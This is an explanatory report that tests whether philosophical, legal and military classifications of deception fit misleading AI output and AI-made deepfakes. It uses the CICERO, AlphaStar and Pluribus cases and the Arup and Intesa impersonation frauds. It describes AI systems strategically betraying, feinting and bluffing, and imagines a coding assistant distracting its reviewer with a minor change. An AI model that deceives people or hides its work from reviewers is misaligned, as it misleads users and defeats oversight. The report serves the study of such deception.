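# How AI-generated content and AI assistants mislead people: classifications of deception and how well they fit

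## What it means to lie, mislead and deceive

Deception, in the broadest sense, means causing someone to form or keep a false belief. Military writers have long distinguished ruses, feints and planted information, philosophers have distinguished lies from omissions, and researchers who study conversation have looked at how speakers exploit what listeners expect. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns in existing material, has added two sources of false belief. One is content people make with it, and the other is the answers of assistants, meaning chatbots or agents built on a language model that answer or act for a user. How well the older categories fit these sources depends first on what counts as deception.

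*AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023), a survey of ways in which AI systems produce false beliefs, mentions a misconception that language models of the time often repeated, that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. The example is old, so it is weak evidence of how a current assistant would answer. But suppose a user asks an assistant about the habit, gets that answer and believes it.

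The sentence is a falsehood because it does not match the world, regardless of who or what produced it. It also misled the user, because misleading someone means causing them to believe something false, whether or not on purpose. Lying depends on what the speaker believes and intends, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. On most philosophical accounts, deceiving someone requires both intending to cause a false belief and succeeding. Whether anybody lied or deceived here is harder to settle, and three families of definition lead to three different conclusions.

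Below, "deception" used alone has the broad sense given in the opening sentence. "Misleading output" means any AI-generated content or assistant answer that tends to produce a false belief, whatever the cause.

### How an assistant arrives at a false answer

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

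P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that came next. The formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true. The model often produces true sentences, and also repeats popular errors, because people write many of both.

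A second stage uses human ratings. Usually, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers that the separate model scores highly. Raters mark down the mistakes they notice, so this stage can make an assistant more accurate as well as more pleasant. But they miss mistakes that they believe themselves, and an answer that pleases them can score higher than a correct one.

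### Definitions that require intent

James Mahon surveys philosophical definitions of lying and deception in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under the traditional definition of lying, a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. All four conditions are necessary, but the statement does not have to be false. Mahon illustrates this with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, while believing that the man is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the statement was true and deceived nobody about where he was, but the prisoner still lied.

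The knuckle answer fails the second condition, since nothing suggests that the model believed the arthritis claim was false. It arguably fails the first as well. On a common account of stating something, which Mahon takes from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, the speaker must believe that the words have a standard use and intend the hearer to recognise that use. People disagree about whether a language model believes or intends anything.

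Deceiving someone is traditionally defined as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed, and it doesn't require a statement. A person can deceive by wearing a police uniform, staying silent, or making a true remark that invites the wrong conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Carson considers two ways of widening the definition. One also counts keeping a person in a false belief that they would otherwise have lost. The other requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true, rather than believe it is false. On this second definition, Michael deceives Gertrude if he has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe, persuades her that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous.

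Michael is the closest of these characters to a language model, which may have no real opinion about knuckles. But he set out to persuade Gertrude, and all of the definitions require an intent to persuade. By these definitions, the opening answer misled the user, but nobody deceived anyone.

Not all philosophers think that deceiving requires intent. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", covers honest mistakes, and some of the writers Mahon cites accept it. Many others object that it is too broad, because a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as deceiving. They call only intentional cases deceiving and use the wider word "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent. The psychologist Aldert Vrij, whom Mahon also quotes, defines deception as a deliberate attempt, successful or not and made without forewarning, to create a belief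 that the communicator considers untrue.

Heather Roff, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues in her IEEE Spectrum article *AI Deception* that an agent needs a theory of mind to have intent. It must have some understanding of itself and be able to reason about what others want, know and are likely to do. If deception requires intent, then an AI system without a theory of mind cannot deceive, and the deceiver in any current case must be a human who uses the system as a tool.

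Roff also notes that where several AI agents interact, some can learn to hide resources or pass on false information because doing so achieves a goal, even though they have no grasp of what deception is. Her everyday example is a badly specified tax assistant that leaves income off a return because this lowers the tax owed. If deception requires intent, no deception occurred, even though the software's pursuit of its objective gave the tax office a false picture. Roff concludes that if intent is not required, existing systems can deceive in many ways. This report discusses the evidence for anything like intent in AI systems later, when it covers their false reports about their own work.

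### Functional definitions

The second family defines lying and deception by what the behaviour does, regardless of the speaker's state of mind. One forerunner, which Mahon quotes from a 2004 book by David Livingstone Smith, defines lying as any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. Park and colleagues adapt this approach to AI, defining deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They say the system need not literally have beliefs or goals. They argue that, for the purpose of reducing risk, it is enough that people would treat the same pattern of behaviour as deceptive in a human. This can be called "functional deception".

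Their best case is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and break them. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of plan can't explain this, because CICERO planned to betray England before it made the promise.

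Park and colleagues also count the knuckle answer as deception, which they classify as imitation. Developers train models to mimic human text, which contains the misconception, so the models repeat it. Park and colleagues also cite a finding that models gave more such inaccurate answers when the user appeared less educated, which is some evidence that the errors follow a pattern.

This verdict is less certain than the one on CICERO because Park and colleagues describe deception in two ways. In one place they refer to false beliefs produced "in the pursuit of" another outcome, and elsewhere to false beliefs as a means to it. CICERO fits both descriptions, since the attack on England depended on England's false belief. The knuckle answer fits only the first, looser one. A model trained to imitate text would produce the same sentence even if no reader ever believed it, so the user's false belief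 is only a by-product. The narrower notion should have its own name, "strategic deception", which means misleading output selected because misleading the recipient serves an objective. This definition includes CICERO's promise to England but excludes the knuckle answer.

A second difficulty concerns confabulation, in which a chatbot makes inaccurate statements that unsuspecting users take for truth. Park and colleagues exclude it because, they say, it does not involve an AI system systematically manipulating anyone. Yet invented facts and repeated misconceptions both come from the same process of continuing text plausibly. The distinction must therefore rest on the word "systematic". The arthritis claim tends to come back whenever someone asks, while an invented detail may change from one attempt to the next. This is a difference of degree, and it means the definition applies to tendencies,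 so a person with a single transcript often cannot tell whether it shows functional deception or an accident.

### The legal test of likely effect

Consumer law offers a third approach. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said it must find a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product.

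The Commission asks whether a practice is likely to mislead, so it need not show that the seller intended to deceive or that any consumer was misled. Intent matters only as evidence. If a seller meant an advertisement in a certain way, the Commission presumes that a reasonable consumer could read it that way. If the seller knew that a claim was false, the Commission presumes that the claim mattered to buyers. Because the test concerns reasonable consumers, a seller is not liable for every misunderstanding. The letter quotes an earlier case, which says that a baker who sells "Danish pastry" does not deceive the few people who might believe that it all comes from Denmark. A seller can still be liable for misleading a significant minority of reasonable people, and fine print will not necessarily correct a false headline.

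The opening answer meets only part of the test. A reasonable user could well believe the sentence about knuckles, and the FTC treats claims that significantly involve health as material. But the test concerns products and services, and the assistant was answering an idle question, not selling anything. If a shop's AI assistant said the same sentence and then recommended joint supplements, the claim would very likely be deceptive, even if nobody at the shop knew it was false.

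When the product is a general assistant, the relevant claim is whatever its developer has led people to expect of it. The FTC took this position in its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026). *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026), an analysis from Stanford Law School, explains the FTC's reasoning. Consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate outputs, so a company deceives them if it steers its system towards other objectives without clearly disclosing this, whatever its motive. Errors that result from technical limits generally do not raise the same concern for the FTC, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

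The proposal thus still requires intent, but in a weaker form. The developer must have steered the system on purpose, even if it didn't want to mislead anybody. Nobody steered the system toward the knuckle answer, so the proposal probably wouldn't cover it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by making the Commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF 2026).

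### Who misleads whom

People disagree over the knuckle answer partly because it is unclear whose act it was. Up to four parties may be involved. The developer trains the model. The deployer, which may be the same company, puts it into a product, such as a shop's help desk. A person uses the tool, and a recipient ends up with the belief.

When someone uses AI to make content for others, the user and the recipient are different people, and the intent-based definitions work much as they always have. Mahon observes that one person can lie to another through an intermediary that is not a person, for instance by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. Similarly, a seller who has an assistant write a glowing testimonial from an invented customer, and then posts it, has lied to the readers. Using the assistant may change how many such testimonials one seller can post. The functional definition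 is less useful here. Park and colleagues exclude deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) from their subject because the person who makes them does the manipulating.

When an assistant answers a question, the recipient is normally the user, and no person wrote the answer. There may still be a person whose intention shaped it, such as a developer who trained the system to favour its own products, or a stranger who planted a false page for the assistant to find. In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that he would resist describing AI agents as having wills of their own, and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable for harm, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. That rule is sensible where somebody gave an instruction, but it does not help with the knuckle answer, because no one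 instructed the model to say anything about arthritis.

The two situations also overlap. A user who believes the assistant's misleading answer and repeats it to a friend has misled the friend without lying, and the friend may never learn that the answer came from an assistant.

### What a good classification has to do

A classification of misleading output is useful only if it meets certain tests. The first is coverage, which means that the documented cases should fit into its categories. A classification made up entirely of intentional acts has no category for the knuckle answer, and adding an "other" category does not count as covering it.

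The categories must also be distinguishable by features that someone can check. If the only way to tell "imitation" from "confabulation" is to ask a model the same question many times, a person with one transcript cannot use the distinction.

A related test is agreement between coders, the people who assign cases to categories. Two of them work from the same written definitions without consulting each other, and a researcher then compares the results. Raw agreement flatters a scheme with few categories, because guesses will often coincide, so researchers commonly correct for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

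κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If coders agree on 80 of 100 cases and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. A high kappa is harder to reach for categories that depend on intent when the speaker is an AI system, because coders can observe only its behaviour and may disagree about whether it can intend anything.

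Finally, the classification should help developers and regulators decide how to respond. Roff points out that what people count as deception affects what seems to need regulation, policy guidance or a technical fix. How they divide deception into kinds matters for the same reason. If an assistant repeats a popular error, the developer can work on the training. If it read a planted page, the remedy involves the sources it searches. If a seller used it to write false testimonials, the case belongs with a consumer-protection agency. A distinction that would change none of these responses may still interest philosophers, but it doesn't help a developer or a regulator decide what to do.

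## Military classifications of deception and their transfer to computers

Armies classify deception so that officers planning an operation have a list of tricks to choose from and intelligence analysts have a list of tricks to look for. These classifications come with many well-documented examples, and researchers began applying them to computers more than twenty years ago. But they were designed for deliberate attempts to deceive an enemy, so they fit poorly when an AI assistant misleads someone by mistake.

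### Nine kinds of military deception

*Victory and Deceit*, a book by James Dunnigan and Albert Nofi, contains a popular list of nine kinds of deception. *Two Taxonomies of Deception for Attacks on Information Systems* (Rowe and Rothstein, 2004) lists them with short definitions and adds examples.

Concealment means hiding forces from the enemy, typically behind terrain or in bad weather. Camouflage hides them by artificial means, such as muffling an aircraft's engines.

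Planted information is false material that the deceiver lets the enemy obtain. Before the Allies invaded Sicily in 1943, they attached a briefcase of false papers to a corpse and dropped it into the sea off Spain. Some of the papers suggested an attack elsewhere in the Mediterranean. The trick, known as Operation Mincemeat, fooled Hitler, though not some of his generals. Dunnigan and Nofi list lies separately, as false statements made when communicating with the enemy. The Mincemeat papers also contained false statements, but they reached the enemy differently. The Germans thought they had found the papers, whereas the recipient of a lie knows who is speaking.

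Displays make the enemy see something that is not there. *Deception 101* (Caddell, 2004) describes how the Allies simulated nonexistent units before the Normandy landings of 1944 by setting out dummy tanks, aircraft and landing vessels and sending false radio messages.

For Dunnigan and Nofi, ruses are tricks such as displays that use the enemy's own equipment and procedures. An impersonator who radios orders to enemy troops is using a ruse. Below, the word has a slightly wider meaning, a trick that works by passing as someone or something the target trusts, such as the Trojan Horse, which the Trojans took for a peace offering.

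A demonstration is a move that suggests imminent action when none will follow. In 1991 the American general Norman Schwarzkopf used ship movements and aggressive patrols, among other things, to convince Iraq that the main attack would go directly into Kuwait with support from the sea. In a feint, the forces actually attack, to draw attention away from the main attack elsewhere.

The last kind, insight, means deceiving the opponent by outthinking them. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Egyptian planners exploited a belief in Israel and the West that Arab armies were inefficient and could not keep secrets or coordinate an attack. A series of false alerts then gave observers a harmless explanation for the build-up along the Suez Canal.

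The categories in the list overlap. The definition of a ruse mentions displays, and insight is a skill that a deceiver may need for any of the other eight. Two coders working separately could easily put the same operation under different headings.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

The deception scholars J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley argued more simply that every deceiver hides something real and shows something false, and they named three ways of doing each. To hide something real, a deceiver can mask it so that nobody notices it, repackage it as something else, or dazzle observers so that they cannot make it out. To show something false, a deceiver can mimic a real thing, invent a new one, or use a decoy to draw attention away. In these terms, the fake units in the false radio messages of 1944 were inventions, and the threat to the Pas de Calais, the French coast nearest England,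 was a decoy to draw attention away from Normandy.

Bell and Whaley thought that hiding and showing always go together. Caddell's advice on dummy tanks illustrates this. An exposed dummy may make the enemy suspicious, so the army should show the dummy by pretending to hide it, using camouflage poor enough that the enemy still finds it.

The six methods also cover verbal deception. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, applied them to propaganda. One of its examples of masking is a message saying that former German chancellor Gerhard Schröder had called Russia's annexation of Crimea legitimate. The message left out his senior positions at companies controlled by the Russian state, so masking here just means omission.

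### Techniques and effects in US doctrine

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, a manual for American commanders, has only four basic techniques:

- A feint is an offensive action that involves contact with the adversary and misleads them about the time or place of the main attack.
- A demonstration is a show of force that avoids contact.
- A ruse deliberately exposes false or confusing information for the adversary to collect and interpret.
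- A display simulates, disguises or portrays friendly forces or capabilities, which may not exist.

Feints and demonstrations mean nearly the same in the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual as in Dunnigan and Nofi's book, but ruses and displays do not. Mincemeat counts as a ruse in the manual but as planted information in the book, and disguising a real unit counts as a display in the manual but as camouflage in the book. Anyone who calls a case "a ruse" therefore has to say whose definition they are using. Dazzling and repackaging also appear in the manual, as smaller-scale tactics that a commander can use within a technique.

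Feints can be hard to identify in a large operation, even though it should be easy to check whether forces made contact with the enemy. Rowe and Rothstein give Operation Bodyguard, the overall deception plan for the Normandy landings, as their example of a feint. But the Allies never landed at Calais or meant to, and the dummy forces that threatened it were displays. The label could be defended because the deception also included real aerial bombing. Large operations combine several techniques, so coders will agree more often if they classify single acts.

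*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) defines deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage" and distinguishes two variants by their effect on the target's uncertainty.

An ambiguity-increasing deception, or A-type, leaves the target unsure what to believe. The target may delay a decision to wait for better information, or spread forces thinly to cover every possibility. In Plan Barclay, the deception plan for the 1943 invasion of Sicily, the British threatened fake invasions of several other places in the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone them. Later German testimony suggests that commanders were confused about both where and when to expect an attack.

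An M-type deception reduces the target's uncertainty by making one wrong answer attractive. In 1941 Germany passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before any attack, and the Germans exploited that expectation. The invasion came as an overwhelming surprise. Daniel and Herbig call this type "misleading", but the letter M is less ambiguous, since an A-type deception can also mislead people.

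Experts disagree about which type Bodyguard was. Daniel and colleagues say it contained many A-type deceptions, while Caddell uses it as his example of the M-type. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say it combined both, because the threats to Norway and the Balkans increased German uncertainty while the story about Calais reduced it. This last answer seems best, and it again comes from looking at the operation's parts separately.

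A further difficulty, according to Daniel and colleagues, is that a deception planned as one type can have the effect of another. Plans to convince a target of one wrong answer often produce general confusion instead when the target hesitates. They therefore suggest placing outcomes on a continuum from utter confusion to complete certainty about the wrong thing. They place the Calais deception about three-quarters of the way towards certainty, because Hitler and most of his generals were fairly sure about Calais but still kept forces along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

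This continuum is useful for AI because it describes the recipient's beliefs. Twenty contradictory AI-written articles may leave a reader unsure what to think, while an assistant's fluent wrong answer may leave the reader certain of one false claim. Both effects can occur without anyone planning them, although Daniel and colleagues would call them deception only if someone had planned them.

### Rating the nine kinds for computer attack and defence

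Neil Rowe and Hy Rothstein of the US Naval Postgraduate School applied Dunnigan and Nofi's list to "cyberwar". They used the term for attacks by a nation or similar organisation on an information system's software and data, rather than its people. They rated how useful each kind of deception is to attackers and defenders, from 0 (inappropriate) to 10 (most appropriate), and split concealment into two kinds.

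| Kind of deception | Use in attack | Use in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ruses | 10 | 1 |
| Insight | 8 | 10 |
| Concealment of intentions | 7 | 10 |
| Feints | 6 | 3 |
| Camouflage | 5 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 3 | 1 |
| Planted information | 2 | 4 |
| Concealment of resources | 2 | 2 |
| Displays | 1 | 6 |
| Lies | 1 | 10 |

These ratings are the two men's own judgements. They give reasons for them but no counts of cases or experimental results.

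Ruses get 10 for attack because most attacks on computers involve passing as something trusted. An intruder pretends to be a system administrator, or a program with malicious changes pretends to be the original. Defenders gain little from ruses, since pretending to be a hacker is hard to exploit. Lies are more useful to defenders than to attackers. An attacker does better to stay unnoticed than to say anything, but a computer under attack can easily falsely report that a file is too big to load or that the user lacks permission. Rowe and Rothstein think this will work because users assume that all system messages are true and are used to baffling error messages.

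Feints get 6 for attack because an attacker can use weak methods first, provoke the defender into overreacting, and then use a different method for the main attack. They get only 3 for defence because a defender who wants to stage a diversionary counterattack must first find the attacker, who may have come in through a chain of hundreds of other computers.

The table does not rank how well the same tricks work on people who use AI. Planted information scores low partly because software can quickly check most false claims about a computer system, for instance by looking for records of normal activity. An assistant searching the web for a company's history has no comparable check, a problem taken up in the later discussion of planted material. But if users do trust whatever a system tells them, they would believe an assistant's false answer just as they believe a false error message.

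Rowe and Rothstein also work out when a computer should start lying to a suspicious user. Let P be the probability that the user is an attacker, B the benefit of deceiving an attacker, and C the cost of deceiving a legitimate user. The expected benefit of the lie is

P × B − (1 − P) × C

which is positive when P is greater than C / (B + C). In their example, someone tries to transfer a file and the computer could falsely claim that the system is down. They set P at 0.2, B at 10 and C at 1. The expected benefit is then 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the lie is worthwhile even though four out of five such users are innocent.

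To compare this lie with other possible tricks, Rowe and Rothstein multiply the result by three suitability ratings, each out of 10, and get 960. This score is meaningful only for ranking the tricks, and the ranking is rough because multiplying treats the ratings as independent, which they concede is not entirely true.

The innocent users in this example also end up with a false belief. The formula counts them as a cost, but none of the nine kinds of deception describes what happened to them, because the defender was trying to deceive someone else.

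### Which part of an action is false

Rowe and Rothstein thought linguistics could provide a deeper classification. In 1968 the linguist Charles Fillmore proposed that every action has a set of roles, called semantic cases, which include the agent who acts, the object acted on, the instrument, the beneficiary and the purpose. Rowe and Rothstein collected 32 such cases and argued that a deception gives the target a false idea of one or more of them. The Trojan Horse, for example, misled the Trojans about the purpose of the gift, about its accompaniment (the soldiers inside) and about whether the war was over.

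In *A Taxonomy of Deception in Cyberspace*, Rowe (2006) argues that the older categories are too coarse to guide planning or detection. "Mimicking" can mean an intruder pretending to be an administrator, which falsifies the agent; one computer pretending to be thousands of sites, which falsifies the object; or a system giving a false error message, which falsifies the cause. A defender would have to look for different evidence in each case.

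Rowe's worked example is a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving away passwords. It appears to come from "Pay-Pal, Inc." and tells the recipient that someone has broken into their account and that new security measures are under way. A link leads to a page that looks just like PayPal's, where the recipient enters an account name and password. Rowe finds five main deceptions:

| Element of the action | What the victim believes | What is true |
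|---|---|---|
| Agent | PayPal sent the message | A criminal sent it |
| Beneficiary | The customer will benefit | The criminal will benefit |
| Purpose | Entering the password improves security | Entering it hands it to a thief |
| Object | The page is PayPal's | The page is a copy |
| Location | The link leads to PayPal's site | The link leads to another site |

Elsewhere in the article he adds the "supertype", the general kind of action the email belongs to, since an attempted theft looks like a routine request from a service provider. The analysis would be the same if a language model had written the email, because the victim would be wrong about the same things. AI can, however, make a false agent more convincing, as in some of the impersonation cases in the next section.

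Whether a category applies to computers depends partly on whom the deceiver is trying to fool. In 2004 Rowe and Rothstein ruled out 11 of the 32 cases for computers. They excluded the beneficiary because an attacker benefits from everything he does, and "location-at" because nobody can inhabit cyberspace. Yet both appear in the phishing example, and the 2006 article says that deception about location-at is impossible, then uses it a few sections later. This is probably because the exclusions concerned an attacker dealing with software, whereas a phishing victim is a person with beliefs about who benefits and where a link goes.

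The ratings for these cases changed as well. Rowe and Rothstein rated deception about the agent at 0 as a defensive method, but Rowe (2007), in *Deception in defense of computer systems from cyber-attack*, rated it at 4, with the example of pretending to be a naive consumer to trap identity thieves. He also gave 8 to secretly monitoring an attacker, which falls under a case that the 2004 article had excluded. In 2006, Rowe had tried to add some data by counting types of deception in 314 articles from a newsletter on computer risks. Only 10 instances involved defence, so the defensive ratings still relied mostly on other reports and his own judgement.

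For AI assistants, the scheme works best when the misleading output concerns something the assistant did or could do. If an assistant falsely says that it has sent an email, the user is wrong about the effect of an action. If it falsely says that it cannot open a file, the user is wrong about a precondition. But most questions people ask chatbots are about the world. The claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a wrong date, an invented court case and a bad recipe would all have to go under "content", just one of the scheme's 32 categories.

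### Feints, demonstrations and decoys by machines

Human attackers can feint against computers in the strict military sense, using one real attack to distract defenders from another. Rowe's example is an obvious denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with requests, used as cover for a subtler attempt to gain administrator privileges.

Game-playing AI systems have learned similar moves. The best-known example is AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Players cannot see parts of the map that are far from their own units. Park and colleagues report that AlphaStar exploited this by appearing to send its troops in one direction while planning to attack elsewhere. This is strategic deception in the sense defined earlier, because the move helps win the game only if the opponent misreads it. Under American doctrine, the move was a feint if the diversionary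 troops fought and a demonstration if they only moved.

Park and colleagues also discuss Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed human players into folding by making large bets with weak cards. This resembles a demonstration too, because the bets were a show of strength that would fail if an opponent called.

Decoys have transferred to computers more successfully than either. A honeypot is a computer that exists only to attract attackers and record what they do, and it can imitate an important system such as a military command network. Rowe and Rothstein built a website that looked like a large directory of files, but everything in it was fake. The "encrypted" documents were the output of a random number generator, and the pictures had nothing to do with the file names. The site was meant to make spies waste time looking for connections. The software produces this decoy automatically, but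 a person chose to deceive intruders.

There seems to be no clear published case of an assistant feinting against its own user. A coding assistant might make a real but minor change and describe it at such length that the person checking its work overlooks a more important change elsewhere. Calling this a feint would require evidence that the assistant emphasized the minor change to distract the reviewer, since assistants often dwell on unimportant details without any such purpose.

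The category may be nearly empty because feints suit contests in which the target has to defend several places with limited attention and the deceiver has to coordinate at least two actions. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is not guarding anything, and a plain false statement would mislead them with much less effort. An agent that works for hours under a busy supervisor is closer to the military situation. A successful feint would also be hard to recognise afterwards, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that assistants never use feints.

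### An adversary, a plan and a target

All of these schemes assume that a deceiver acts on purpose against somebody. Whaley's 1982 essay *Toward a General Theory of Deception* explicitly excludes unintentional misrepresentation and self-deception. Caddell likewise requires that deception be intentional and aim at an advantage for the deceiver. He applies this rule to the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that John F. Kennedy used as an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. The gap did not exist. Caddell says the same claim was misinformation if Kennedy did not know this and disinformation if he did.

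The military definitions also require the victim to act on the false belief. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) defines the target as the enemy decision-maker with the authority to make the decision the deceiver wants. American military planners consider in turn whether the target sees the deceptive event, whether the target believes it, and what the target then does. Daniel and colleagues add that the deceiver must benefit from the target's action, and they measure success by that benefit. Most philosophers would say that a person who believes a lie and does nothing about it has still been deceived, but a military planner would consider the operation a failure.

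These requirements make sense for a manual. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCTP 3-32F* (2024), a current guide to deception, is meant to help Marines plan, carry out and assess it, so it doesn't need to cover honest mistakes, which are unplanned. Many uses of AI also meet the requirements. A criminal who has a language model write phishing emails has victims, a plan and a benefit in mind, and the nine kinds, the six methods and the semantic cases all apply with little adjustment.

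An assistant's mistaken answer meets none of these conditions. The user is not an adversary, nobody chose them as a target, and nobody gains if they believe the arthritis claim. Bell and Whaley's pairing of hiding and showing does not fit either, because the answer shows something false without hiding anything real. Bell and Whaley insist on hiding, and Daniel and colleagues put secrecy at the centre of deception, because a deceiver always has some truth to protect, but there is no such truth behind the knuckle answer.

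Military writers recognise that false information can reach the wrong people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to identify and isolate the information their own deceptions generate, because their staff might take it for fact and pass it on to them. The Joint Chiefs also want to keep it out of public statements. Military writers treat this as a hazard to manage, but have no name for an officer who believes a story meant for the enemy.

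Research on animals suggests that one of the assumptions, that the deceiver plans the deception, can be dropped. In *Unweaving the Web*, a RAND study for the US Army, Gerwehr and Glenn (2002) compare military deception with deception by animals and plants, and rank deceptions by sophistication, from static through dynamic and adaptive to premeditated. A cuckoo's egg looks enough like the host bird's eggs for the host to accept it, although no cuckoo planned the resemblance. Natural selection favoured eggs that hosts failed to detect.

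Training on human ratings could in principle shape an assistant in a similar way, by favouring whatever makes a wrong answer convincing to the raters, without any plan to mislead. But Gerwehr and Glenn still define deception as an ability that gives an advantage by making an opponent's perceptions inaccurate. The cuckoo gains from the host's error, but a model that repeats a popular mistake gains nothing from the reader's belief, so even this broader scheme does not cover that case.

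## False identities and fabricated scenes made with AI

Of the military kinds of deception, ruses and displays apply most easily to AI-generated content. Software can create a ruse by copying the face and voice of someone the target trusts, or a display by producing a realistic picture of an event that never happened. Both categories describe AI-assisted fraud well, but they fit less well once a clip spreads beyond its first audience, or when no person planned the deception.

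### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of a multinational company received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the UK head office. The email invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a question in the city's legislature. The American television station KEYT reported that the mention of a secret transaction made him suspect phishing.

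He joined the call anyway, and the other people on it looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. Police said all of them were imitations, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake software to imitate them. The local newspaper The Standard reported that the false finance chief spent most of the meeting giving payment instructions and then ended it in a hurry. The worker received more instructions by instant message, and within a week he had made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he tried to check that the money had arrived, and nobody at the company knew about the order or the meeting. In May, Fortune (2024) identified the company as Arup, a British engineering and design firm.

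Accounts differ on whether the people on the screen interacted with the worker. In Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026), a Czech article on AI fraud, they answer the worker's questions. The Hong Kong police believe that the fraudsters had recorded the whole conference beforehand and that there was no interaction. The police version is more reliable because they investigated the case. If they are right, the fraudsters needed a setting in which the worker would not ask anything. A police inspector told The Standard that subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors, and that scammers pretend to be very busy so that they can leave before anyone asks for clarification.

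In terms of Rowe's semantic cases, the worker was wrong about the agent, because criminals gave the orders, and about the purpose, which was theft, and the beneficiary. A forged letter could have produced all three errors, and the thieves had already tried to produce them by email. The video also made him believe that several colleagues were present and going along with the plan, which Rowe's scheme would treat as a falsehood about accompaniment, and he took a recording for a live meeting. The claim that this overcame his doubts presumably comes from the worker, who has a reason to stress how convincing the thieves were. But the order of events supports him, since in the Czech account he sent nothing until after the call.

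The meeting was also a display, because it showed him people who were not there. The Arup fraud is therefore best described as a ruse carried out through a display, which Dunnigan and Nofi's definition of a ruse allows.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), he says that the criminals did not compromise any of the company's systems. Out of curiosity, he later tried to make a live deepfake video of himself with free software. It took about 45 minutes, and the result wasn't very convincing.

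### Officials and executives

In June 2025, someone used a synthetic voice to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. The State Department thought the impostor was probably trying to gain access to information or accounts. It warned all US embassies and consulates (Fortune, 2025). Goldman (2025) wrote that there was no public evidence that the recipients had been fooled. The traditional definition of deception requires success, so under it this was only an attempt.

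A similar trick succeeded in Italy the same year. Fraudsters imitated the voice of an Italian minister and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, according to Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*. Moratti later got the money back.

The best-documented successful case of 2026 also comes from Italy. In February, the chairman of Fideuram, a private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The fraudsters then confirmed the request by phone, using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. The chairman asked his finance department to make the transfers, and about €95 million left the bank, mainly for China and Hong Kong. Banks and authorities recovered roughly €53 million. Reuters first reported the case in *AI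 messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), relying on two unnamed people. The banks declined to comment.

In an indictment announced in November 2026, American prosecutors describe a much larger operation with the same structure. They allege that three men and their associates took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026), someone would use AI to imitate the voice or image of the victim company's chief executive, tell an employee about a confidential deal, and refer them to outside lawyers, whom the group allegedly also impersonated. The largest loss the article lists is $11.6 million, by a British financial technology company.

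*Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one approach to a New York investment bank, which began with an email sent through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached. The men have not stood trial and are presumed innocent.

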